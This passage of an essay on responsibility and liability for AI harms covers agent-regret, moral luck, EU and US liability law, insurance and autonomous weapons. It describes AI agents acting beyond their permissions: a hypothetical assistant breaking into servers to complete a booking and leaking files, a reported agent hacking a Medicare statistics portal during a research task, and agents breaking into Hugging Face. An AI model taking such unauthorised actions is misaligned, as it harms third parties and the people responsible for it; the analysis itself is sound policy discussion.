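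Kneer and Christen write that nobody defends the view that robots should be blamed, but Altehenger and colleagues had published a limited defence of it sixteen days earlier. Surveys can't settle whether robots deserve blame, because a majority can be wrong about who deserves it.

Surveys matter more to arguments that rely on intuitions we supposedly all share, as Da Silva's definition of a responsibility gap does. If the intuition is that somebody must be responsible, Kneer and Christen's participants shared it. But many of them were willing to hold a machine responsible, and hardly any philosopher who worries about the gap would accept that as a way of closing it.

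## What is owed to the people harmed, and who must pay?

After the midnight booking, Z has servers to repair, and some of the people whose files leaked have lost savings. Blaming the assistant won't help them, because it has no money. Even if nobody at Y was at fault, most of us would hesitate to say that the victims were unlucky and must bear their own losses, because somebody built the assistant, sold it and made money from it. We would say roughly that if lightning had struck Z's data centre. Several philosophers have argued that people can owe something for harm that wasn't their fault, and legislators in Europe and America are debating when to make companies pay.

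### The lorry driver's regret

Kiener's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own comes from a 1976 essay by Bernard Williams. Williams was mainly interested in how the driver feels. A passer-by who saw the accident would wish it hadn't happened, but the driver wishes that *he* hadn't done it, and he will probably want to do something for the family, even if it can only be symbolic. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. It isn't guilt, because the driver knows he did nothing wrong. His friends will tell him so, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once.

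If Kiener is right that the driver owes the child's parents an answer, the driver could hardly give them a decent one while feeling nothing. This counts against the objection a sceptic could raise, that the driver's feeling is a natural confusion he should try to get over.

Y can't feel regret, though its engineers can. The engineer who feels worst may be a junior one with no power to compensate anybody. Y can still find out what happened, tell the victims and try to put things right, as a person with agent-regret would want to do.

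Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams, described a wider puzzle. We normally think people are to blame only for what they control. But if two drivers fail to check their brakes, and one kills a child while the other gets home safely, we blame the first far more, and a court may send him to prison, even though both did the same thing wrong. Nagel called this *moral luck*. He couldn't see how to remove it, because luck also affects our characters and the situations we face. If we discounted everything luck influenced, there would be hardly anything left to blame people for.

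Susan Wolf later suggested, as a compromise, that outsiders should blame both drivers equally for neglecting their brakes, but that the unlucky driver should accept a special connection with the death and respond to it in a way the other has no reason to. Her view works well for AI companies. If ten companies skip the same test and only one company's assistant breaks into a server, all ten deserve the same criticism, but that company should also compensate its victims.

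### Keeping the winnings

In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré gave a reason for making people answer for bad luck. He compared acting under uncertainty to placing a bet. If a shopkeeper opens in a new street and customers come, we let her keep the profit and the credit, even though much of her success was luck. It would be unfair to let her keep her profits but pass her losses to the neighbours. Honoré thought it was fair to make people take both the gains and the losses if the rule applied to everyone and each person was capable enough to gain from it over time.

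This argument applies closely to Y. Its engineers didn't foresee every booking the assistant would manage to make, but when the assistant works out how to use an unfamiliar website, Y collects the subscription fee and probably advertises the result. A company that takes credit for unplanned successes has weak grounds for denying responsibility for unplanned failures.

Honoré's argument gives no rule for dividing a loss among several people who stood to gain. Alice wanted her place in the class, and Z earns money by storing documents. Y is still the best candidate to pay, because it gains from every booking and can spread the cost over all its customers. Scale is also a problem, because a small firm might earn $50,000 from a tool that does $5 million of damage, which is more than the firm could expect to gain.

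### Stepping forward

David Enoch argues that we sometimes have a duty to *take* responsibility for things we aren't responsible for. Suppose a toddler breaks a neighbour's window while his father is watching him as carefully as anyone could. If the father says that toddlers do that sort of thing and closes the door, he has behaved badly. On Enoch's view, taking responsibility is rather like making a promise, because it gives the neighbour a claim on the father that she didn't have before.

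Elinor Mason has defended a similar idea for close relationships. If you forget to feed a friend's cat and then insist that nobody can control what they forget, your friend may wonder how much you care about the friendship. This explains why friends should own up to their lapses, but it applies less to the people whose files leaked, because they have never heard of Y.

Trystan Goetze applied the idea to computing in 2022. He thinks engineers are *morally entangled* with what their systems do, somewhat as parents are with what their children do, and should take responsibility for it even when they aren't to blame. Kiener wants someone suitable to step forward after an AI accident, and thinks that person becomes answerable just by saying that they are.

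Victims usually want an explanation, an apology, money for what they lost, and some assurance that it won't happen to anyone else. On Kiener's view, a person who takes responsibility owes them the explanation and perhaps the apology, but not obviously the money. Honoré's argument is a better basis for that. The apology is harder to get right if nobody was at fault. The lorry driver's apology falls somewhere between "I'm sorry this happened to you", which anyone could say, and "I'm sorry I did wrong", which would be false.

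One objection is that this kind of responsibility is too easy to take. If a company becomes answerable only by volunteering, it can choose the date, the spokesman and the wording, and avoid discussing compensation. Enoch could say that a company which refuses to volunteer acts wrongly, but that wouldn't restore anyone's lost savings. A defender might reply that promises are also voluntary and still bind us once we make them. But a promise has a definite content, whereas "We take full responsibility" commits a company to very little until somebody says what it will do. So one should look at whether the company took on any burden it could have avoided.

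### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent the task of researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to the Portuguese newspaper Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

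Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who made the incident public on 24 September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

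| What a victim might want | What OpenAI did | What was late or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Described the intrusion by email, offered a briefing and evidence, and sent a senior executive to answer questions | 29 days passed before the email, which went to a public inbox |
| Apology | Apologised in a blog post and again at the hearing | Both came after Albanese's announcement |
| Compensation | Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* mentions no offer to pay | The government had to set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation |
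| Prevention | Promised immediate notice of future breaches, more monitoring, and a review of testing back to November 2025 | Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of its review |

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. That would justify waiting a few days, but it is a weak excuse for waiting a month, because the agency could have helped establish the facts and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in the meantime. Kwon accepted this, telling the hearing that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

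The email was also worded so that a hurried reader could have mistaken it for a helpful tip from a researcher. It mentioned a "security vulnerability" and said a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", although it went on to disclose that the model had read program files and created a small test file.

There is decent evidence, though, that OpenAI was not trying to get off as cheaply as possible. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written, so the company could have kept quiet. Information Age reports that OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents and is spending over $500,000 a day looking for further incidents. It could have avoided these costs, at least for a while, but none of that money goes to the people affected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Kwon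 also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, which is good advice but awkward coming from OpenAI.

OpenAI was lucky as well. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the company says the agent accessed data including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. If the same flaw had led to patients' records, the same delay would have been a scandal. On Wolf's view, OpenAI deserves roughly as much criticism for the delay as it would have in that case, but owes much less compensation. Its staff weren't relying entirely on luck, because their review had found no sign of access to patients' records. Most of what the public knows about the agent's activity still comes from OpenAI, and not every report matches its account. Dinheiro Vivo writes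 that the agent consulted credentials, while OpenAI's email said there was no evidence of this.

A reporting law would have left less to OpenAI's discretion. Fortune (2026) notes that no American law requires the company to disclose incidents like these. The EU's AI Act gives makers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious. If a 15-day limit had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to write to the Australians by 27 August, two weeks before it did. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which would secure an explanation but not compensation. Both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome such a requirement.

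### Careless companies and dangerous products

To get compensation, victims usually have to show either that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. In a negligence claim, as Keith (2026) summarises it in *Panel*, the victim has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. If reasonable care wouldn't have prevented the accident, she bears the loss herself. Under strict product liability, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

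The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the two rules also affect how much people engage in risky activities. Suppose Y takes every reasonable precaution, and its assistant still does $30 million of damage a year to strangers. Customers value the assistant at $20 million a year more than it costs Y to provide. Under negligence, Y owes the strangers nothing and keeps selling the assistant, although it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, Y has to pay the $30 million, so it will limit what the assistant can do, charge more, or take it off the market.

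The argument can go the other way if a product replaces something worse. In the earlier example, a robotaxi fleet killed 60 people on trips where human drivers would have killed 100. Suppose the human drivers would have been careless in 50 of those cases. If drivers pay only for carelessness and the taxi company pays for every death, the drivers would pay for 50 deaths and the company for 60, even though its fleet is safer. Making human drivers strictly liable too, as Germany largely does for the keepers of cars, would remove this distortion. The families would certainly prefer that to excusing the taxi company.

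### Software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the most important new example of strict liability for AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some guides give 9 December because a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day. The directive expressly counts software as a product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds that this includes cloud services, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

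The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. That could be hopeless when the product is a neural network, so the directive gives her some help. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that type of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that she would face excessive difficulties even with the evidence, the court will presume a defect, or its connection with the damage, once she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

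Suppose the woman in the patterned coat, whom a carefully tested car failed to detect, had died in Europe. Her family would probably lose a negligence claim, because nobody was careless. Under the directive, they could argue that driving into a pedestrian is an obvious malfunction. The company would answer that its car is much safer than a human driver, and that nobody is entitled to expect a car that detects every pedestrian. The directive defines a defect as a lack of the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", which doesn't settle whether to judge the car by its average record or by this failure. If courts look only at the average, the family could get nothing, and strict liability would help them little more than negligence law.

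The company also has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. This is harder to prove than reasonable care, because the defence fails if the knowledge needed to find the defect existed, even if a careful company would not have run the necessary test. After the first death, the company knows about reflections on patterned coats, so it can't easily use this defence for a later death if it could still have updated the car's software. Member states may continue to exclude the defence altogether if they already do so, or introduce an exclusion for particular products if the public interest justifies it.

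When several companies contributed to the harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any one that is liable, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. This largely solves the practical side of Kiener's problem of having too many people to ask, at least for compensation. A company owes the victim no less when a hacker or thief also contributed to the harm.

But only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Compensation covers losses that result from such harm, but not purely financial losses.

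| Who is harmed | Negligence | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The family of the woman in the patterned coat | Probably nothing, because everyone took care | Probably compensation, unless the company can defeat the claim that the car was defective |
| Z, whose servers the assistant broke into | Possibly, if Y was careless, though many courts restrict claims for purely financial loss | Nothing, because Z is a company |
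| A stranger whose savings thieves stole using her leaked files | Possibly, with the same restriction | Nothing for the savings |
| A stranger whose family photographs the assistant deleted | Possibly, if Y was careless | The cost of recovering the photographs |

So the directive does very little for the victims of the midnight booking. The assistant exposed their files, and exposure isn't on its list of covered harms. They would have been better off under the directive if the assistant had wiped the files instead. They might still have a claim under European data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

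It probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's incidents in 2026 either, even if they had happened later, because OpenAI was testing or training internal models that it hadn't put on the market, and the main victims were a company and a government agency. It's odd that the biggest reform in the field would miss the incidents that started most of the recent public argument about AI liability.

### The proposal Brussels withdrew

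A separate proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, could have helped companies like Z because it covered companies as well as individuals. It would have kept negligence claims but made them easier to prove. Victims could have asked courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

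On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued about reviving the withdrawn liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. She wants a liability law that also covers development and testing, which the withdrawn proposal wouldn't have fully covered. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a complete rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who runs the Commission's technology policy, had said much the same in Dublin the week before, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

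Kokalari's reply partly misses the point. The AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, which may well prevent some accidents, but the fines don't go to the victims. A better argument for her side is the burden of adding more law before anyone knows how the rules already adopted will work. Courts have not yet issued any judgments under the product directive, and its presumptions may achieve much of what the withdrawn proposal was meant to achieve.

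Britain is earlier in the process. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for injuries and some property damage, but lawyers doubt how far it covers software. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposes to include software and AI systems, to compensate people for destroyed data, and to let courts presume a defect where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. It also suggests some way of sharing the risk in such cases. The consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the final report is due in late 2027. For now, English claims over bad advice from a chatbot depend on older rules about negligent statements and defamation. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* lists these rules among the subjects of another legal review.

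### "The AI did it"

In North America, the argument has mainly been about whether a company can avoid liability by blaming its software. In a 2024 case before a Canadian tribunal, Air Canada argued in effect that its chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information, was a separate entity responsible for its own answers. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline to what the chatbot had said.

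California has written a similar rule into law. According to The Indian Express, Assembly Bill 316 prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. The company can still argue that its own conduct didn't cause the injury, or that other people share the responsibility. So Y couldn't defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the assistant had acted on its own, but Z would still have to show that Y was careless, and Y could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. Blaming the assistant is a bad excuse, and it's doubtful that it would often have worked even without the law.

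Laws against hacking have a more serious problem when they require intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who *intentionally* gets into a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. A person's intention is usually easy to infer from how he broke into a server, but when an AI agent breaks in, the people at the company may not even know. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention would let us say that the assistant intended the intrusion, but Congress wrote the act to apply to what people intend.

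If a human secretary had broken into Z to get Alice's document, a court could sometimes attribute her intention to her employer. American law doesn't treat a computer program as an employee or a legal agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the program counts as an instrument of whoever uses it, which makes it hard for a company to disown what the program did. This helps a victim who is suing for carelessness. But an instrument has no intentions for a court to attribute to anyone, so the rule hinders a victim who has to prove intent.

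Courts have said little about this. In August 2026 an appeals court decided that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered customers' private Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for the customers, so the decision doesn't show how a court would treat agents that nobody had sent. A lawsuit by Hugging Face against OpenAI could have been a clearer test, but Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has brought a separate case.

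Two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to change the mental state the law requires. On 1 October 2026 they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises. A business that knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such conduct. The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November.

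Hawley promotes his approach with the slogan "if you break it, you pay for it" (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The slogan describes strict liability, and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, calls his position strict, but the bill's standard for developers is much closer to negligence. It depends on what developers should have known and whether their safeguards were reasonable, so a careful developer could avoid paying even if its agent did terrible damage.

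That restraint is right for criminal punishment. Prison for a blameless developer would be unjust, and prison for a careless one is hard to justify outside the most dangerous activities. Murphy says that company heads would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison, but "had reason to know" is a low standard for so severe a penalty. Compensation doesn't have to require the same degree of fault. Putting both in one bill makes it tempting to use a single standard, which would probably either send people to prison too easily or make it too hard for victims to get paid.

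Senator Josh Hawley has also sponsored a bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin that deals more directly with compensation. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that victims can sue, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Some courts are already moving that way. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead. But many American courts find a design defective only if the maker could have adopted a reasonable safer one, so product liability in those courts can end up close to negligence too.

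### Passing the bill to customers

AI companies can also try to settle in advance who pays. Dickinson Wright quotes one major provider's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Y's terms similarly stated that Alice remained responsible for what her assistant did.

Terms like these can't take away the claims of Z or the people whose files leaked, because none of them agreed to the terms. Under the EU directive, a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. But a contract can determine who finally pays. Suppose a florist pays $50 a month for an assistant that does $400,000 of damage to strangers, and a court finds both the florist and the developer liable. If the florist has agreed to cover the developer's losses, she owes the full $400,000, which is far more than she can pay. If the victims can collect only from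 her, they will bear most of the loss themselves.

Such an agreement may be fair between two large companies. A bank can read the terms, test the product, negotiate the price and buy insurance. Honoré's argument weighs against applying the same terms to the florist, because the developer keeps the gains from thousands of customers like her while she bears unlimited losses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text evidently treats such terms as a problem, since it includes a title on unconscionable limits to liability.

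Users also face smaller surprises. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. She may well have to pay, because in nearly every American state an electronic agent can make a binding contract that no human has looked at. A separate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would develop standards for recording what a user has allowed an agent to do. Good records would at least show whether she had set a price limit.

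### Insurance

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined two drivers who let their attention wander for the same moment. One hits a motorcyclist and owes him millions, while the other drives on and owes nothing. This is Nagel's moral luck applied to debt. Insurance removes much of the unfairness, because both drivers pay similar premiums in advance and the motorcyclist gets his money whichever of them hit him. Most countries make drivers buy insurance, because a victim who wins in court still gets nothing if the driver has no money.

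Keith reports that experts at a discussion in Washington in October 2026 considered compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, each operator of an American nuclear power plant buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, up to a limit. This gives the operators a reason to watch one another, and victims know where the money will come from. But victims or taxpayers bear any costs above the limit.

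The experts pointed out that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. It expects ten fires and will almost never have to pay for more than 25. Now suppose it covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw makes every copy fail this year. The average is still ten claims a year, but most years will have none and a bad year will have 10,000. The insurer would need to hold enough money to pay all of them, which it couldn't raise from premiums based on the average.

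Ordinary accidents involving a single customer are easier to insure, so legislators could start by requiring cover for those. Insurers might also encourage safety by giving discounts to companies that test their systems well. To do this, they would need to recognise good testing, and at present they know less about it than the companies do.

### Pomeranians and wolves

Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have proposed borrowing from medieval English law on dogs. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them.

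| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed. Society mostly tolerates it |
| High risk | "Pit bull", such as a self-driving car. It needs closer regulation, and the owner is liable | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create more agents. Regulators should keep them away from anything dangerous |

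Their example of a low-risk "Pomeranian" is MyCity, a New York chatbot that wrongly told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese a rat had nibbled. To keep high-risk "pit bulls" from becoming untraceable "wolves", Weinstock would give them digital "dog tags" recording their owner, permissions and abilities. If nobody can trace an agent to a human being, he suggests treating the agent itself as legally liable, as a corporation is, and paying victims from industry insurance pools or government funds.

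The dog tags are a good idea, since victims can't claim against an owner they can't find. Even Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI contacted it. Making the agent itself liable is much less attractive. A corporation can pay damages because it has property, but an AI agent would have only what someone had set aside for it. A company could then give its riskiest agents very little and shift liability to them. The insurance pools would compensate victims even if the agent weren't liable.

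The magazine seems wrong to present the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI owned those agents, ran them on its own computers and was able to stop them. In the researchers' terms, they were pit bulls that got out of the yard, and making the owner pay requires no new legal category. Wolves would be agents that kept running after their makers had lost control of them.

The proposal would do better not to copy the traditional common-law rule that an owner was strictly liable for a bite only if he already knew that his dog was dangerous. People say that this rule gives every dog one free bite, and many American states have since abolished it. It would suit AI companies very well, because they replace their models every few months and could claim that each new model had no record of causing harm.

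## How does this differ from the harm done by a weapon?

An AI errand assistant or a self-driving taxi can injure someone as badly as a weapon can. But most people who use one, like most dog owners, don't want it to hurt anyone, while an army buys a weapon to be able to hurt people. Because a weapon's users may have wanted the injury, they need a different kind of justification for it.

### When an injury counts as success

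A delivery robot that runs into a woman on the pavement and breaks her ankle has failed, whereas a missile that hits the tank its operators chose and kills the crew has worked. The robot's maker can therefore treat every injury as a fault to remove. It can fit soft bumpers, limit the speed and make the robot stop whenever its sensor readings conflict, and people will still get their parcels. A weapon's maker can't do the same, because a warhead too weak to hurt a bystander would also be too weak to destroy a tank. The maker has to design the weapon to injure the right people, which is much harder to specify and test.

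A faster or stronger delivery robot may be more dangerous, but customers don't buy it for the danger. Weapons customers do ask for longer range and bigger warheads, both of which increase the damage a mistake can do.

A robotaxi company easily meets the conditions about intention in the doctrine of double effect. An army can't use the doctrine to justify killing an enemy tank crew, because it intends to hurt them as a way of winning.

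### Who may be attacked

The usual justification for killing the crew is that soldiers are *liable to attack*, meaning they have lost their normal protection by taking part in the fighting. On Michael Walzer's traditional view, this applies to soldiers on both sides. The philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees, arguing that people who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their protection. On either view, if an attack doesn't wrong a soldier, something about him explains why. Elaine Herzberg was hit by a car while crossing a road in the wrong place in Tempe, and nobody thinks she lost her normal protection by crossing there.

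Civilians aren't liable to attack, but the law still lets armies kill some of them. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules.

- Under the rule of distinction in Article 51, forces may not target civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. They also may not attack indiscriminately, for instance with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target.
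- Under the rule of proportionality, also in Article 51, they may not attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Under the rules on precautions in Article 57, they must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit.

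Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar station beside a village. He expects a daytime strike to kill twelve villagers and a night-time strike to kill two, and neither number is excessive given the radar's importance. The daytime strike passes the proportionality test, but it still breaks Article 57 if he could feasibly have waited until dark. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, says that riskier operations generally require more care.

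The treaty gives no number for "excessive", so the rule has the same vagueness that critics find in double effect's demand for a proportionate reason. But the rule clearly allows a commander to go ahead sometimes while expecting two villagers to die. Those villagers are in much the same position as the pedestrians in the earlier example, whom a taxi fleet endangered for its riders' benefit.

The company in that example had no good justification to offer the pedestrians. If it argued that their deaths were not excessive in relation to its expected market share, it would probably face prosecution. An army has a better justification because a ban on all civilian deaths would rule out nearly any war, including a war of self-defence. But that justification depends on having a good cause. McMahan argues that an unjust aggressor has none to weigh against the villagers' lives, even though the law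 applies the same rules to both sides.

The law of war requires an attacker to stop when the facts change. AI companies have not always required this of themselves. In June 2026, when an alert showed OpenAI's staff that agents in a hacking test were doing something unexpected, they advised that the test could continue.

### Accepting danger to spare others

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer demands that soldiers accept some danger to themselves to spare civilians. One of his examples is from a soldier's memoir of the First World War. The safest way to clear cellars in a French village was to throw a grenade in before looking, but the soldier and his companion shouted down the steps first because civilians might be hiding there. They shouted twice, heard nothing, and were about to throw their grenades when a young woman answered.

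Shouting could have gotten the soldiers killed if enemy troops had been in the cellar. Walzer thinks there is a limit to the danger soldiers must accept, though he doesn't say exactly where it is. But his principle explains what is wrong with an army that shifts all of its risk onto civilians.

Uncrewed weapons make this demand easier to meet. A drone can fly low or wait for a clearer view without endangering a pilot, so the extra care may put only the drone at risk. Troops on the ground may still need a fast strike to save their lives. But where no soldier is in danger, an army has less excuse for a hurried attack than the men at the cellar had.

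The harder braking considered earlier for the taxi fleet follows a similar principle, since riders would accept more danger to spare pedestrians. Y could follow the principle with less harm, because nobody gets hurt if Alice misses her class.

### Accidents with weapons

An army can kill civilians without aiming at them in at least three ways.

| Type of harm | Example | Closest case with a harmless product |
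|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | The commander strikes the radar at night, expecting two villagers to die | A robotaxi company launches a fleet that it knows will kill some people |
| Mistaken target | Software identifies a school bus as an army lorry | The crewless ship's software fails to recognise a vessel |
| Malfunction | A fin jams and the missile lands in the village | The ship loses its connection to the operator on shore |

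*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an "unintended engagement", which covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Under this definition, expected civilian deaths within the legal limits are not a failure, so a weapon can kill the two villagers and still do everything its users required of it.

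Scharre, a defence analyst, shows what autonomy adds by comparing two weapons that home in on radar signals. An operator has to launch the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and destroys a radar it finds by flying into it. If both weapons were liable to mistake a civilian object for an enemy radar, the Harpy would have far more time and space in which to come across such an object.

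An operator launching a HARM can consider whether the particular radar is next to a hospital, but one launching a Harpy can only judge the likely harm from attacking radars somewhere in the area. The precautions in Article 57 are harder to apply to the Harpy because nobody has considered the particular target.

A person who approves each strike can't prevent every mistake, but he can stop after the first one. Scharre uses *damage potential* to mean the harm a failing system could do before anyone can correct it. A Harpy can destroy only one wrong target, while a fully autonomous drone carrying several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out. When Alice told her assistant to ask first, she wanted the same protection that approving each strike provides.

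Copies of a weapon can also share a flaw. Thousands of identical drones might make exactly the same mistake on the same day, which is unlikely with thousands of soldiers because people differ. This resembles the insurer's problem with 10,000 businesses that depend on one AI model, but the drones carry explosives. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that armies have their own reason to keep a person involved, because the weapons could attack their own side faster than people can intervene.

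Testing can't remove every flaw. Scharre cites estimates that very rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Some errors appear only in use. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters nearly crashed when their computer systems failed as they crossed the international date line.

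These problems also affect civilian software, but weapons have to work against enemies who try to make them fail by hacking them or feeding them false data. A weapon can also do unintended harm when it hits a lawful target. Suppose two countries are close to war and an armed drone on patrol destroys an enemy radar. The drone identified the radar correctly, but its commander hadn't wanted to start a war. The nearest civilian case may be the flash crash, in which no program malfunctioned either.

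### Sparrow's argument

In each of these accidents, someone might still be to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that nobody may be to blame when a sufficiently autonomous weapon does harm. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It identifies them correctly. Perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wants revenge for the robots they destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial.

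Sparrow considers three candidates for blame, including the programmers, who might be at fault if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

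The commander looks like a better candidate for responsibility, since we already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they can choose targets, and he argues that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to punish an officer for its choice.

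Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because punishment couldn't make it suffer. If engineers did build a machine whose suffering moved us as a person's does, sending it to war would defeat the purpose of replacing soldiers with machines, because we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's.

He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commanders don't control, but they don't understand enough to bear full responsibility for killing. Autonomous weapons could have both features, and he thinks they may for a long time.

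Sparrow adds a premise about war to the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described three years earlier. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

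An obvious remedy is to make a person approve every attack, but Sparrow expects this to be temporary. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't.

### Does the commander have control?

Himmelreich (2019) replies in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that a commander can control a risk without controlling each strike. By his definition, someone controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not come about without that order.

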